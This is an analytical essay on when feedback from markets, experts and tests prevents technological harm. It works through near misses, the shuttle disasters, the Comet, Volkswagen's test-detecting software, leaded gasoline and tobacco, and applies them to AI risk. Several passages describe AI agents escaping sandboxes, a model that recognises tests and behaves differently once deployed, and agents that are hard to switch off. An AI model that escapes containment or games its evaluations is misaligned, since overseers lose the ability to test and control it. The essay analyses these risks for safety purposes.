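The business researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley ran experiments on a related mistake, treating a lucky escape as a success. In work published in 2008, they asked students, NASA staff and space contractors to assess the manager of an imaginary spacecraft project. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped investigating a possible design flaw and gone without an outside review. Some participants read that the mission went perfectly. Others read that the flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because it happened to be facing the sun at a helpful angle. In a third version, the angle was unhelpful and the mission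 failed.

Participants rated a manager who made the same decisions in every version of a mission. They blamed the manager when the mission failed, but when only luck prevented a failure, they rated the manager almost as highly as when the mission went perfectly. A boss who judges people this way will promote some whose bad decisions happened to turn out well.

Another experiment put participants in charge of a rover on Mars. They learned that a severe sandstorm was almost certain, and that driving through it carried a 40 percent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three quarters of those who knew about the earlier storms chose to drive on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

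When the researchers asked, both groups put the risk at 40 percent. The people who knew about the lucky escapes were just more comfortable taking it. One could defend the drivers if they had lowered their estimate, since surviving several storms is some evidence that storms are less dangerous than the official figure suggests. The rover was imaginary, though, and people might be more careful with a real one.

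Near misses don't always make people complacent. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more precautions when a description of the event stressed how close it had come to disaster. So the precautions people take after a near miss depend a lot on who writes the incident report. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment and harms nobody, one manager can truthfully report that the company contained the problem quickly, and another can truthfully report that the test environment failed to hold the agent.

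LeCun has noticed a similar problem in AI research. He tells Manyika that in company laboratories he has seen ideas "bubble up the hierarchy and appear amazing" because nobody challenges or checks them. His remedy is to publish, so that outsiders can find the mistakes. He is talking about scientific ideas, but "this model is safe" is also a scientific claim, and engineers who reach that conclusion in private can fool themselves in the same way.

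### Being heard, and being able to stop

On the night before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, correctly saw danger in the unusually cold forecast. They feared that the rubber rings in the booster joints would seal too slowly in the cold, and they recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA's managers pushed back, and the engineers' data were not very convincing, since gas had also got past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then talked among themselves, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Although the engineers had warned the right people in time, they had no veto, and the company withdrew its objection.

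Often the warning doesn't get even that far. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of another shuttle, *Columbia*, during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, so managers had grown used to it. NASA engineer Rodney Rocha asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. He wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but he never sent it to the managers. *Columbia* broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board.

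Rocha's hesitation seems normal. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Many were afraid of looking like complainers or spoiling a working relationship, and others thought speaking up would change nothing. The study was small, and most of the issues were everyday ones, such as a colleague's poor work. People may be braver when lives are at stake, but they still have the same reasons to stay quiet, and an engineer who is only 20 percent sure of a disaster will probably look like a complainer.

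Silence also misleads the people at the top. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations, expected in the 1990s to find that the best hospital teams made the fewest mistakes with drugs. Instead, the better-led teams had more mistakes on record, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report them. If staff at an AI company raise few concerns, its chief executive can't easily tell whether the product is safe or the staff are afraid to speak up.

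Pinker ("Don't build one") and LeCun ("we won't deploy them") don't address who has the power to stop. A company can replace an engineer who refuses to work on a dangerous system. Even if the chief executive cancels the project, a rival may carry on, so LeCun's "we" would have to include every company able to build the system.

Pinker argued in 2019 that stopping a superintelligent AI would be easy. He wrote that without human help it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", because people would have to give it control of the physical world. LeCun made a similar point in Paris when he said that AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. These arguments offer some reassurance about an isolated machine that only answers questions. But companies now sell AI agents for their ability to use computers with little help, and customers who depend on those agents will object if somebody switches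 them off.

### Testing the turbojet comparison

LeCun is right that engineers made jet travel safe without knowing in advance how they would. But TIME's editors added a note to his interview saying that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners had killed thousands of passengers.

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, began carrying passengers in 1952. Its makers were competent and had tested it. In early 1954, two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea and put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water, where they repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland redesigned the plane, and other manufacturers learned from its mistake.

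LeCun is right that nobody would fly a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet. But the Comet had been tested before it carried passengers, and the tests had missed something. It became a step towards safe flying because there were still investigators, a spare fuselage and plenty of time after the crashes.

Suppose a new technology has 20 fatal flaws, and testing has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. On average, two flaws remain when the product enters use. If it's an airliner, there are two crashes, engineers fix the causes, and people have a safe plane. If the first failure kills everyone, the engineers need to have found all 20 flaws beforehand, and the same quality of work gives them only about a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) of doing so.

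Pinker's evidence from falling accident rates has the same limitation. He credits the decline to feedback from accident statistics, which don't exist until people have had accidents. Yudkowsky objects to relying on this method for superhuman AI because, he argues, people who get it wrong on the first try will be dead and can't learn from the mistake.

### Will weak systems give enough warning?

LeCun answers that the first try won't be with a superintelligence. He has called a "hard takeoff", in which an AI suddenly becomes vastly more powerful, "utterly impossible". In Seoul he argued that AI improves gradually in many different areas, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly. In his view, early systems will be weak and will fail in ways people can survive, and engineers will fix those failures and build something slightly stronger, much as aircraft makers did.

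The best argument on the optimistic side is probably that if weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones, people can learn most of what they need while the stakes are low. For example, when a weak AI lies clumsily, its makers have a chance to find out why it lies. This doesn't require exceptional engineers.

But some failures may appear only in strong systems. An AI that can't take over anything has no opportunity to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could. A system clever enough to recognise a test might also pass it and behave differently afterwards, as in "AI 2027". This could happen even if progress is gradual, because one more small improvement could be enough to make deception work.

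Even if the warnings come, they might not help. Slow progress gives engineers more chances to notice a problem, but also more time to get used to it. The damage to the shuttle's O-rings got worse over several years and two dozen flights. If the first damaged ring had nearly destroyed the shuttle, NASA would probably have grounded the fleet. Engineers might learn how to control AI from a long series of incidents, each a little worse than the last and none of them fatal, or they might come to see such incidents as normal.

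LeCun's reaction to the escapes by AI agents in 2026 shows how hard it can be to agree on what a warning means. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called them "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes at labs that often don't understand computer security. He may well be right about the cause, but "preventable" only means that competent people could have stopped the escapes, and at some of the world's leading AI companies they hadn't.

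## Five features that decide whether feedback prevents harm

Market incentives and expert vigilance both work well as safeguards for toasters. If a toaster catches fire, its owner knows at once what happened and which company made it. She returns it to the shop, warns her friends and perhaps sues. The maker loses money, and its engineers can take the burnt toaster apart to see what failed. The next toaster can become safer without anyone being unusually honest or clever.

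*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises the standard economic reasoning about when market incentives lead companies to make safe products. If a company knows how safe its product is, and buyers can find out before the sale or by watching what happens to other people, buyers will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. If either side lacks this information, the company will tend to spend too little on safety.

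The engineers' half also depends on feedback. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, though Klein admired experts' instincts and Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. The situation must give regular signs of what is coming, and the expert must have had long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses who had cared for many sick newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests did. Stock pickers also get plenty of practice, but public information hardly predicts share prices, so experience mostly raises their confidence rather than their accuracy.

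Confidence alone is poor evidence that a judgment is right. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Engineers can calculate and test, so they depend less on intuition than he did, but they still need it to decide which odd results deserve a closer look.

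Five features of a product's feedback structure determine how much it resembles the toaster's.

### Who gets hurt

The "harm bearer" is whoever the harm falls on, which can be the maker, its customers or outsiders. This feature matters most for the self-interest argument. Suppose a solvent costs a workshop $10 a can less than a safer one, but its fumes do $50 of damage to the neighbours' health. The workshop is satisfied and orders more. The neighbours can't punish the maker by taking their business elsewhere, because they were never customers.

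Economists call such a harm an externality, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. A single fault can harm several groups. In their example, a carmaker recalled vehicles whose faulty brakes endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. The brakes that protect pedestrians also protect the customer, but no customer shares the interests of the people living near the solvent.

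Companies may also neglect safety when the people at risk are their own customers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a generally optimistic essay about AI, says companies have often competed by neglecting safety, including in steamboats, mining and meatpacking. Meat buyers couldn't judge how safe the meat was. The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem with second-hand cars in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will pay only an average price for either, so the owners of sound cars have little reason to sell. Likewise, a company has little reason to spend an extra $5 a can on a safer solvent if its customers can't tell the difference.

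Toaster buyers can't judge the wiring either, but they hear about it when faulty toasters cause fires. So a buyer's ignorance is most harmful when the other features are also bad.

Experts also tend to be somewhat more vigilant when they bear the harm from their own mistakes. A parachute designer who makes the first jump, for example, has a good reason to admit ignorance. Kahneman and Klein found that engineers and weather forecasters usually refuse to give opinions outside their own field, and suggest that this is partly because they face direct consequences when they are wrong.

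### When the harm appears, and whether anyone can trace it

"Delay" is the time between the decision and visible harm. If a solvent damages its users' livers after 20 years, the maker may eventually have to pay, but that prospect is a weak deterrent today. At an interest rate of 8 percent, a company can cover a $100 million bill due in 20 years by setting aside about $21 million now. The manager who approved the solvent will probably have retired by then.

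Delay weakens the vigilance argument at least as much. A chemist who sees every day whether a solvent removes paint gets very good at predicting it. The same chemist may be just as confident about whether the solvent damages the liver, despite having had no feedback on that. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise". Auditors, one of their examples, may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing fraud. They think professionals become overconfident when they get ample feedback on their short-term judgements but feedback on their long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

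Traceability is how certain someone can be about which product and maker caused a harm. Slow harms are often hard to trace, but fast ones can be too. A guest who gets food poisoning at a buffet is ill by morning but may never learn which of thirty dishes caused it. A slow harm can also be very easy to trace, as it would be if a hair dye made by only one company turned its users green after thirty years.

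Traceability also depends on how many people are affected and who is doing the tracing. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 normally gets a certain liver disease, and the solvent raises this to 2 in 1,000. Among 2,000 users, there will be about four cases instead of two, which nobody would notice. Among 2 million, there will be about 4,000 instead of 2,000, which a statistician with good records would almost certainly detect. But half of those 4,000 patients would have fallen ill anyway, and no doctor can say which half. If a court requires each patient to show that the solvent "more likely than not" caused the illness, the patient loses because the odds are exactly even. A regulator could still ban the solvent based on the totals.

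Poor traceability weakens the self-interest argument by protecting the maker from lawsuits and bad publicity. It also weakens the vigilance argument, because engineers can't fix a fault they don't know about.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses traceability to explain why some kinds of AI have had better safety incentives than others. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Cruise, a robotaxi company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Researchers still dispute what harm social media feed algorithms have done, and the companies running them have had much less reason to change. The comparison is imperfect because a regulator removed Cruise's licence, though the regulator also needed to know whose car it was.

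The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace back to their source". A diffuse harm is spread thinly over many people. If a product costs each of a million strangers two dollars, most won't notice and hardly any will complain. The report cites works on environmental policy, tobacco and the financial crisis for this claim. The claim therefore generalises from much the same disasters that critics of AI companies cite, and it shouldn't count as separate evidence that AI resembles them.

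### Whether people get a second chance

"Survivability" means whether people can learn from the first serious failure and try again, which is different from how many people it kills. A parachute that doesn't open kills its user, but the failure is survivable in this sense because the maker can still correct the design and other jumpers can use the new one. It would not have been survivable if everyone who knew how to make parachutes had jumped together with the same faulty model.

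LeCun's comparison with jet travel relies on this feature, because engineers were still there to learn from the Comet's crashes. Unsurvivable harm is also where the judgment-proof problem is worst. *AI as Normal Technology*, which is otherwise optimistic, warns that if one company's AI controlled almost every consumer device, its failure could bring down civilisation, and the company's bankruptcy would be "little consolation". The essay proposes preventing any company from becoming that powerful.

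Fatal failures can also distort the evidence people learn from. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives the example of failed entrepreneurs. Because failed entrepreneurs disappear from view, people who look at the businesses around them overestimate a new one's chances. Customer reviews of parachutes are skewed in the same way, since anyone killed by a faulty parachute can't leave a review.

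### How well tests predict use

"Test fidelity" is how well behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. It lets people foresee a harm, whereas traceability lets them find the cause afterwards.

Hogarth and his co-authors separate the setting in which people learn something from the setting in which they apply it. They call a learning environment "kind" if the two settings match closely, so that experience is a good guide, and "wicked" if they differ systematically, so that experience misleads. The classic example of a wicked environment involves a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was admired for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and he was always right because he was infecting them with his hands.

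A wicked environment can also be mundane. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores. The manager never sees how the low scorers would have performed, so the company's records can't show whether the test rejects good people.

Product tests can mislead in the same way. A company might test its toasters on a thousand slices of white bread, while its customers toast buttered bagels. Testing more toasters on white bread would reduce the error from an unlucky sample, but the company still wouldn't learn how its toasters handle butter.

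Test fidelity matters mainly to the vigilance argument, because without it competent engineers can do everything right and still see no sign of danger. It also matters to the self-interest argument, which depends on the company knowing what harm from its product might cost it, but a company with a misleading test may sincerely expect to pay nothing.

A reliable test is the only one of the five features that can reveal a danger before anybody is hurt, so it can make up for weaknesses in the others. If a two-week laboratory test reliably showed which solvents damage livers, engineers wouldn't need to wait 20 years to find out. A parachute maker can drop a dummy a thousand times before anyone jumps. But a good test doesn't give the maker a reason to act on the result, so neighbours exposed to the solvent would still have to rely on somebody's conscience or the law.

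### Why the features don't simply add up

If everyone who makes parachutes jumped together and the parachutes failed, the harm would be quick and easy to trace, and it would fall on the makers themselves. The feedback would be as good as in the toaster case on those three features, but it would be useless because nobody would be left to use the information.

The slow solvent has the opposite problem. People survive its first harm and have plenty of time to study it, but they may learn too late. If the first users fall ill after 20 years and sales double every five years, the maker will by then be selling 16 times as much as it did at the start. Even if it stops selling that day, people already exposed will keep falling ill for another 20 years. Factory owners will have built their equipment around the solvent and will resist a ban.

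*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in society that it is hard to change. Askell and colleagues have a similar worry about a "wait and see" strategy, in which buyers judge an AI system's safety by tracking its failures. That might work for a toaster, but it exposes people to whatever harm comes first, including irreversible harm.

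One very bad feature can therefore make the others useless, much as one broken link can make the vigilance chain fail, so a product with four good features out of five is not 80 percent safe.

People can improve a bad feedback structure, however. A patient can't judge a new medicine by looking at it, and may not connect a side effect with a pill taken months earlier. But drug companies must run extensive trials before they can sell it. These trials compare patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't, which makes side effects easier to trace and can reveal them before millions of people are exposed. Grey and Segerie credit approval rules, liability and insurers with keeping drug companies from competing by cutting safety, and they think AI lacks most of these protections.

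### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a hard case for this scheme because the emissions test was good and the cars still defeated it. From about 2008 the company sold diesels in the United States with software that detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars gave off up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs.

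Most of the features were unfavorable to feedback from the start. The pollution from Volkswagen's cars harmed outsiders, while drivers got a car that performed well. Lung disease can take years to develop, and nobody could trace one person's asthma attack to one company's exhaust. Society could survive the harm and learn from it, but for years there was little to learn from. Neither customers nor victims stopped Volkswagen, as one would expect from these features.

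Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, and admitted the cheating in September 2015, after American regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The affair eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Self-interest failed to deter the people responsible, presumably because they didn't expect anyone to look.

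The Volkswagen case requires two refinements to the idea of test fidelity. The first is to specify whose test it is. The regulators' test misled the regulators, but people inside Volkswagen knew that the cars behaved differently on the road, so better engineers would not have helped.

Fidelity can also collapse when a product responds to the test itself. The laboratory emissions test might have worked well enough on a car without cheating software, but repeating it on a Volkswagen programmed to cheat would have given the same wrong result every time. Exposing the cheating took a test that the car's software didn't recognise. An AI model that can detect when people are testing it could create the same problem, possibly without anyone having programmed it to cheat.

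The road tests also quickly improved traceability. Doctors still couldn't link a particular illness to Volkswagen, but regulators could link the excess pollution to the company, which was enough to punish it. Even when a harm is untraceable, the conduct that causes it can be easy to trace if a rule forbids that conduct and somebody checks.

### What the features can't settle

All five features are matters of degree. Hogarth and colleagues note that their division into kind and wicked environments simplifies a continuum, and that prediction can be harder in a kind environment with a lot of random noise than in some wicked ones. A test that is right 95 percent of the time may be excellent for toasters but far too unreliable for parachutes.

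Another limitation of the features is that they only help predict whether people would catch a danger if there were one, not how likely the danger is. Any harm from a new brand of bottled water might be slow and almost impossible to trace, which would make its feedback structure terrible, but the water could still be harmless. *AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because the true risk might turn out to be zero. Someone who believes that can accept every criticism of AI's feedback structure without being alarmed.

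A more awkward limitation is that anyone comparing AI with past disasters can choose the features that give the answer they want. A critic might point out that AI companies are rich, like tobacco companies, and an optimist might reply that companies can update software overnight but not cigarettes. They also choose the features already knowing how the disasters turned out. It helps that some of the research behind these five features concerned nurses, auditors and second-hand cars rather than disasters, but someone else could reasonably have added a sixth.

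One protection is to choose the questions before looking at the cases, and to ask them about one hazard at a time. A toaster might burn its owner's hand today, and its coating might give off something harmful for years. Those hazards need separate answers. In AI, a chatbot's bad legal advice and a loss of control also need separate answers because they have little in common. The table below is blank for readers to fill in as they go through the cases.

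| Feature | What to find out | Leaded gasoline | Cigarettes | 737 MAX | 2008 crisis | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm bearer | Does the harm fall on the maker, its customers or outsiders? | | | | | |
| Delay | How long after the decision does harm become visible? | | | | | |
| Traceability | How surely can people tie the harm to a product and its maker? | | | | | |
| Survivability | Can people learn and try again after the first serious failure? | | | | | |
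| Test fidelity | How well do tests predict behaviour in use, and whose tests are they? | | | | | |

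## Leaded gasoline and tobacco

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to sell more powerful cars, but the engines knocked. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of gasoline and air harder before the spark lights it. With the gasoline of the time, though, squeezing too hard made some of the mixture explode by itself, which caused a hammering noise and wasted power. Charles Kettering, the company's head of research, and Thomas Midgley, an engineer who worked for him, spent years looking for an additive that would prevent this. On 9 December 1921 their laboratory tried tetraethyl lead, and two or three grams per gallon stopped the knock.

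People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous when General Motors put leaded gasoline on sale in 1923, fourteen months after its researchers discovered that a lead compound prevented engine knock. Drivers somewhere in the world could still buy it in 2021.

### The alternatives to lead

*Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) found, from General Motors files that became public in 1991, that Midgley's team had studied several cures for knock besides lead. Two months before the discovery, Midgley drove a high-compression car fueled by a blend of gasoline and 30 percent alcohol from Dayton to a conference in Indianapolis. Benzene, which came from coal, also worked. Meanwhile, oil companies were learning to refine gasoline that knocked less without additives.

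Lead's advantage was that a car needed so little of it. Kovarik (2005) reports in *ETHYL* that a penny's worth treated a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley told Kettering that they could count on at least 20 percent of the country's gasoline sales, at three cents a gallon. Americans bought about eight billion gallons a year, so that share would have brought in roughly $48 million a year before costs.

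Historians disagree about how much choice the company had. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, is very critical of the industry but still credits lead with making the modern car possible. Kovarik thinks the substitutes were good enough and that General Motors knew it. Replacing all gasoline with alcohol would have used about half of American crops, but that wasn't necessary. A 10 percent blend would have taken about 830 million gallons of alcohol a year, roughly eight times what American distillers made for industry in 1921, and Prohibition was in force. That sounds slow and expensive but possible. Benzene would have been a poor substitute because it causes leukaemia.

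Better refining is the strongest evidence for Kovarik's view. It raised gasoline's octane rating by 20 to 30 points, while the usual dose of lead added about nine. In 1960 one of Midgley's former colleagues said refining had been the major factor, and Frank Howard, who had defended lead for Standard Oil in the 1920s, agreed.

It is also unclear how far greed was the motive. Kettering expected American oil to run out within decades, and he saw lead as a temporary way to get high-compression engines on the road, which could later switch to alcohol. In late 1924 a German company showed him another additive, iron carbonyl, and he drafted an excited telegram calling it cheap and "non-poisonous". It fouled spark plugs when he tried it, although the Germans disputed that it damaged engines and later sold it in Europe. Within months of the telegram, his partners had removed him from the presidency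 of the lead business. Midgley's and Kettering's laboratory notebooks and the company's board minutes are missing from the archives, so historians may never settle what each man was thinking.

### Deaths that people could see

The first people tetraethyl lead killed were the workers who made it. DuPont, the chemical company that owned a third of General Motors, made most of the supply at a plant in New Jersey. Its workers called it the "House of Butterflies" because so many hallucinated flying insects. Standard Oil of New Jersey then built its own plant at Bayway, using a cheaper and more dangerous process. In September 1924 visiting DuPont engineers watched men there scrape steaming lead through a floor grate with shovels and boots. The engineers said they were shocked, but Standard's people dismissed their concerns.

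Five Bayway workers died the following month, some of them in straitjackets. Rosner and Markowitz calculate that more than 80 percent of the plant's 49 workers died or suffered severe poisoning. An internal DuPont history later recorded 17 deaths across all the companies' plants.

DuPont's engineers had judged the danger correctly and told the right people, but they couldn't stop the work. Their own bosses were in a hurry too. Irénée du Pont had written in 1923 that the staff should treat the project "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over possible competitors.

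After the deaths, Midgley appeared before reporters, poured tetraethyl lead over his hands and sniffed at a bottle of it for a minute. He had spent part of the previous year recovering from lead poisoning. This makes him a natural example for Yudkowsky and Soares, since few people had a stronger personal reason to take the danger seriously. But he seems to have believed that motorists were safe. He wrote privately that poisoning the public was "almost impossible", since nobody would keep getting leaded gasoline on their hands. Midgley could tell whether the engine knocked each time he ran a test, but he had no such feedback on what exhaust did to people over twenty years. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger in 1922, Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, although it had no experimental data.

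The factories did become safer. New Jersey shut the Bayway plant, and DuPont moved to enclosed, ventilated equipment, though four more men died in the new unit before it worked properly. Kovarik concludes that the companies repaired conditions in the plants and overlooked the exhaust. The contrast is useful because the companies, the chemical and the decade were the same in both cases. When a man snatched at imaginary butterflies just after leaving a lead plant, the cause was obvious, but nobody could tell whether exhaust had made a particular child near a busy road slightly slow at reading.

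### Who had to prove what

General Motors had already hired the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust, and Rosner and Markowitz trace how the contract changed. In 1923 the company asked the bureau not to give progress reports to the press. By June 1924 it had the right to comment on every manuscript. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, asked for and got the right to approve the manuscripts, which gave it a veto over government research into its own product.

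The bureau released its findings the day after the last Bayway death. Its staff had exposed animals to engine exhaust and concluded that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets was unlikely. Critics at Harvard pointed out that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate the way it does in a street.

In May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington, where Howard described lead as an "apparent gift of God". Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, answered that a company might control conditions inside a factory, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

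Henderson wanted the makers to prove that their product was harmless before selling it widely. Most public health officials at the conference thought it unfair to ban something without proof of harm. The president of their national association said that nothing in the death statistics of large cities justified a ban. He was right about the statistics, but leaded gasoline had been on sale for only 27 months, so a slow poison wouldn't have shown up in the death counts yet.

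Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities. It compared those who had worked with leaded gasoline for up to two years with those who hadn't. Some had slightly damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. To estimate how much lead reached the air, the committee relied on an Ethyl test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. An engine can't store lead indefinitely, so a short test was bound to underestimate how much escaped.

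In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer and wider use might cause chronic disease that its study couldn't detect, and urged Congress to fund further research. Ethyl resumed selling the additive, and the government did not continue the research.

For about forty years, Ethyl's medical director, Robert Kehoe, and his colleagues produced most of the evidence on lead and health, at the industry's expense. Kehoe taught that lead in the body was natural, that the body got rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. (American doctors now follow up children whose blood lead level reaches 3.5.) So critics had to prove harm, while the industry paid for nearly all the research that might have found it.

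### Finding out what normal was

Someone outside health research upset this arrangement. Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Stray lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he had to design an extremely clean laboratory. He realised that the levels Kehoe called natural already reflected contamination. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about a thousand times its natural amount of lead.

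Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that other scientists could demolish it. That would be odd behaviour for someone who knew he was lying, so Kehoe may have been sincerely wrong. If everyone in a study has a lot of lead in their blood, comparing them with one another will make lead look fairly harmless. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that by the late 1970s, 99.8 percent of young American children had blood lead levels above 5 micrograms per decilitre. Researchers had almost no unexposed children to compare them with.

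The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman partly got around this by collecting the baby teeth of about 2,500 schoolchildren. Teeth store lead for years, whereas blood mostly shows recent exposure. He found that children with more lead did worse at school, even after he allowed for differences such as family income. Scientists working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating his data, and repeated inquiries cleared him.

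Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. He and Needleman won the scientific argument, but the first federal limits on lead in gasoline didn't depend on either of them. Needleman's main results came too late. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the rule as young employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency, using studies of lead in roadside dirt and dust. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they explain that they avoided relying on Patterson because the industry had attacked him so heavily that a court might have rejected the whole rule if it rested on his work. Bridbord got the job because the agency needed a doctor for a press conference and its most senior health official was away. The federal health department opposed them, partly because its officials thought the real problem was lead paint.

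### The catalytic converter

Leaded gasoline might have lasted much longer if lead had not happened to ruin a device for controlling other pollutants. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut three of those pollutants by 90 percent. General Motors judged that the best way was a catalytic converter, which sits in the exhaust pipe and uses platinum to break pollutants down. Lead ruins the platinum, so in January 1973 EPA required filling stations to offer unleaded gasoline by July 1974.

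The health rule followed in December 1973 and limited the lead in gasoline overall. Ethyl sued, and a three-judge panel struck it down, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976. The court held that regulators could act as a precaution without first proving actual harm, though Henderson had asked for something stronger in 1925.

Newell and Rogers attribute much of the phase-out to new cars, which needed unleaded fuel because lead damaged the platinum in their catalytic converters. Much of the lead was therefore removed to protect converters rather than children's brains. Bridbord and Hanson reply that the health rule sped up the phase-out, guarded against the possibility that carmakers would develop a converter that tolerated lead, and gave other countries a reason to act. The EPA later cut the lead allowed in a gallon of leaded gasoline by more than 90 percent (EPA 1985). Between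 the late 1970s and about 2000, the share of young American children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 percent, which Bridbord and Hanson credit mainly to the change in gasoline.

Market incentives helped end the use of leaded gasoline, but only after Congress had changed what carmakers needed. General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, so by the 1970s its interests favored unleaded gasoline. Poorer countries took longer to switch. According to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002, and Algeria became the last to stop selling it for cars in July 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft continued to use leaded fuel.

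### How much damage lead did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 points each. They used blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016. Because there are no good national figures for earlier years, they estimated children's blood lead levels back to 1940 from the relationship between blood lead and leaded gasoline use after 1976. They then sorted each year's children into seven bands of exposure, took the IQ loss for each band from earlier research, and multiplied it by the number of people in that band. Americans born between 1966 and 1970 had the largest estimated loss, an average of 5.9 points.

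The total covers childhood lead exposure from every source, including paint and pipes, so it overstates the harm from gasoline alone. The figures for people born before the mid-1970s also depend on a statistical model. But gasoline was the largest source for most of the period, and even half the estimated harm would be very large.

Almost nobody could have detected the loss in one child. A person whose IQ is 98 but would have been 104 doesn't know it. The same researchers later estimated the effects on mental health, and one of them said in Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) that for most people lead would have been "like a low-grade fever". The damage may still be appearing. *Historical Atmospheric Lead Concentrations (1960‐1974) and Memory Problems Half a Century Later* (Brown, Lombard and colleagues, 2025) compared old measurements of lead in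 the air with memory problems that people over 65 reported between 2012 and 2021.

### What the cigarette companies knew

Smokers were much easier to study, because plenty of people didn't smoke. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Doll had half expected cars or road tar to be the cause of the rise in lung cancer. Of 649 men with lung cancer, only two had never smoked, compared with 27 of 649 men in hospital with other illnesses. The cancer patients were also about twice as likely to be heavy smokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported similar results in the United States the same year, and in 1953 they and a colleague produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on the animals' skin.

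The companies' scientists also had access to these papers. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the research for the company and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. British tobacco scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that all but one of the people they had met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug.

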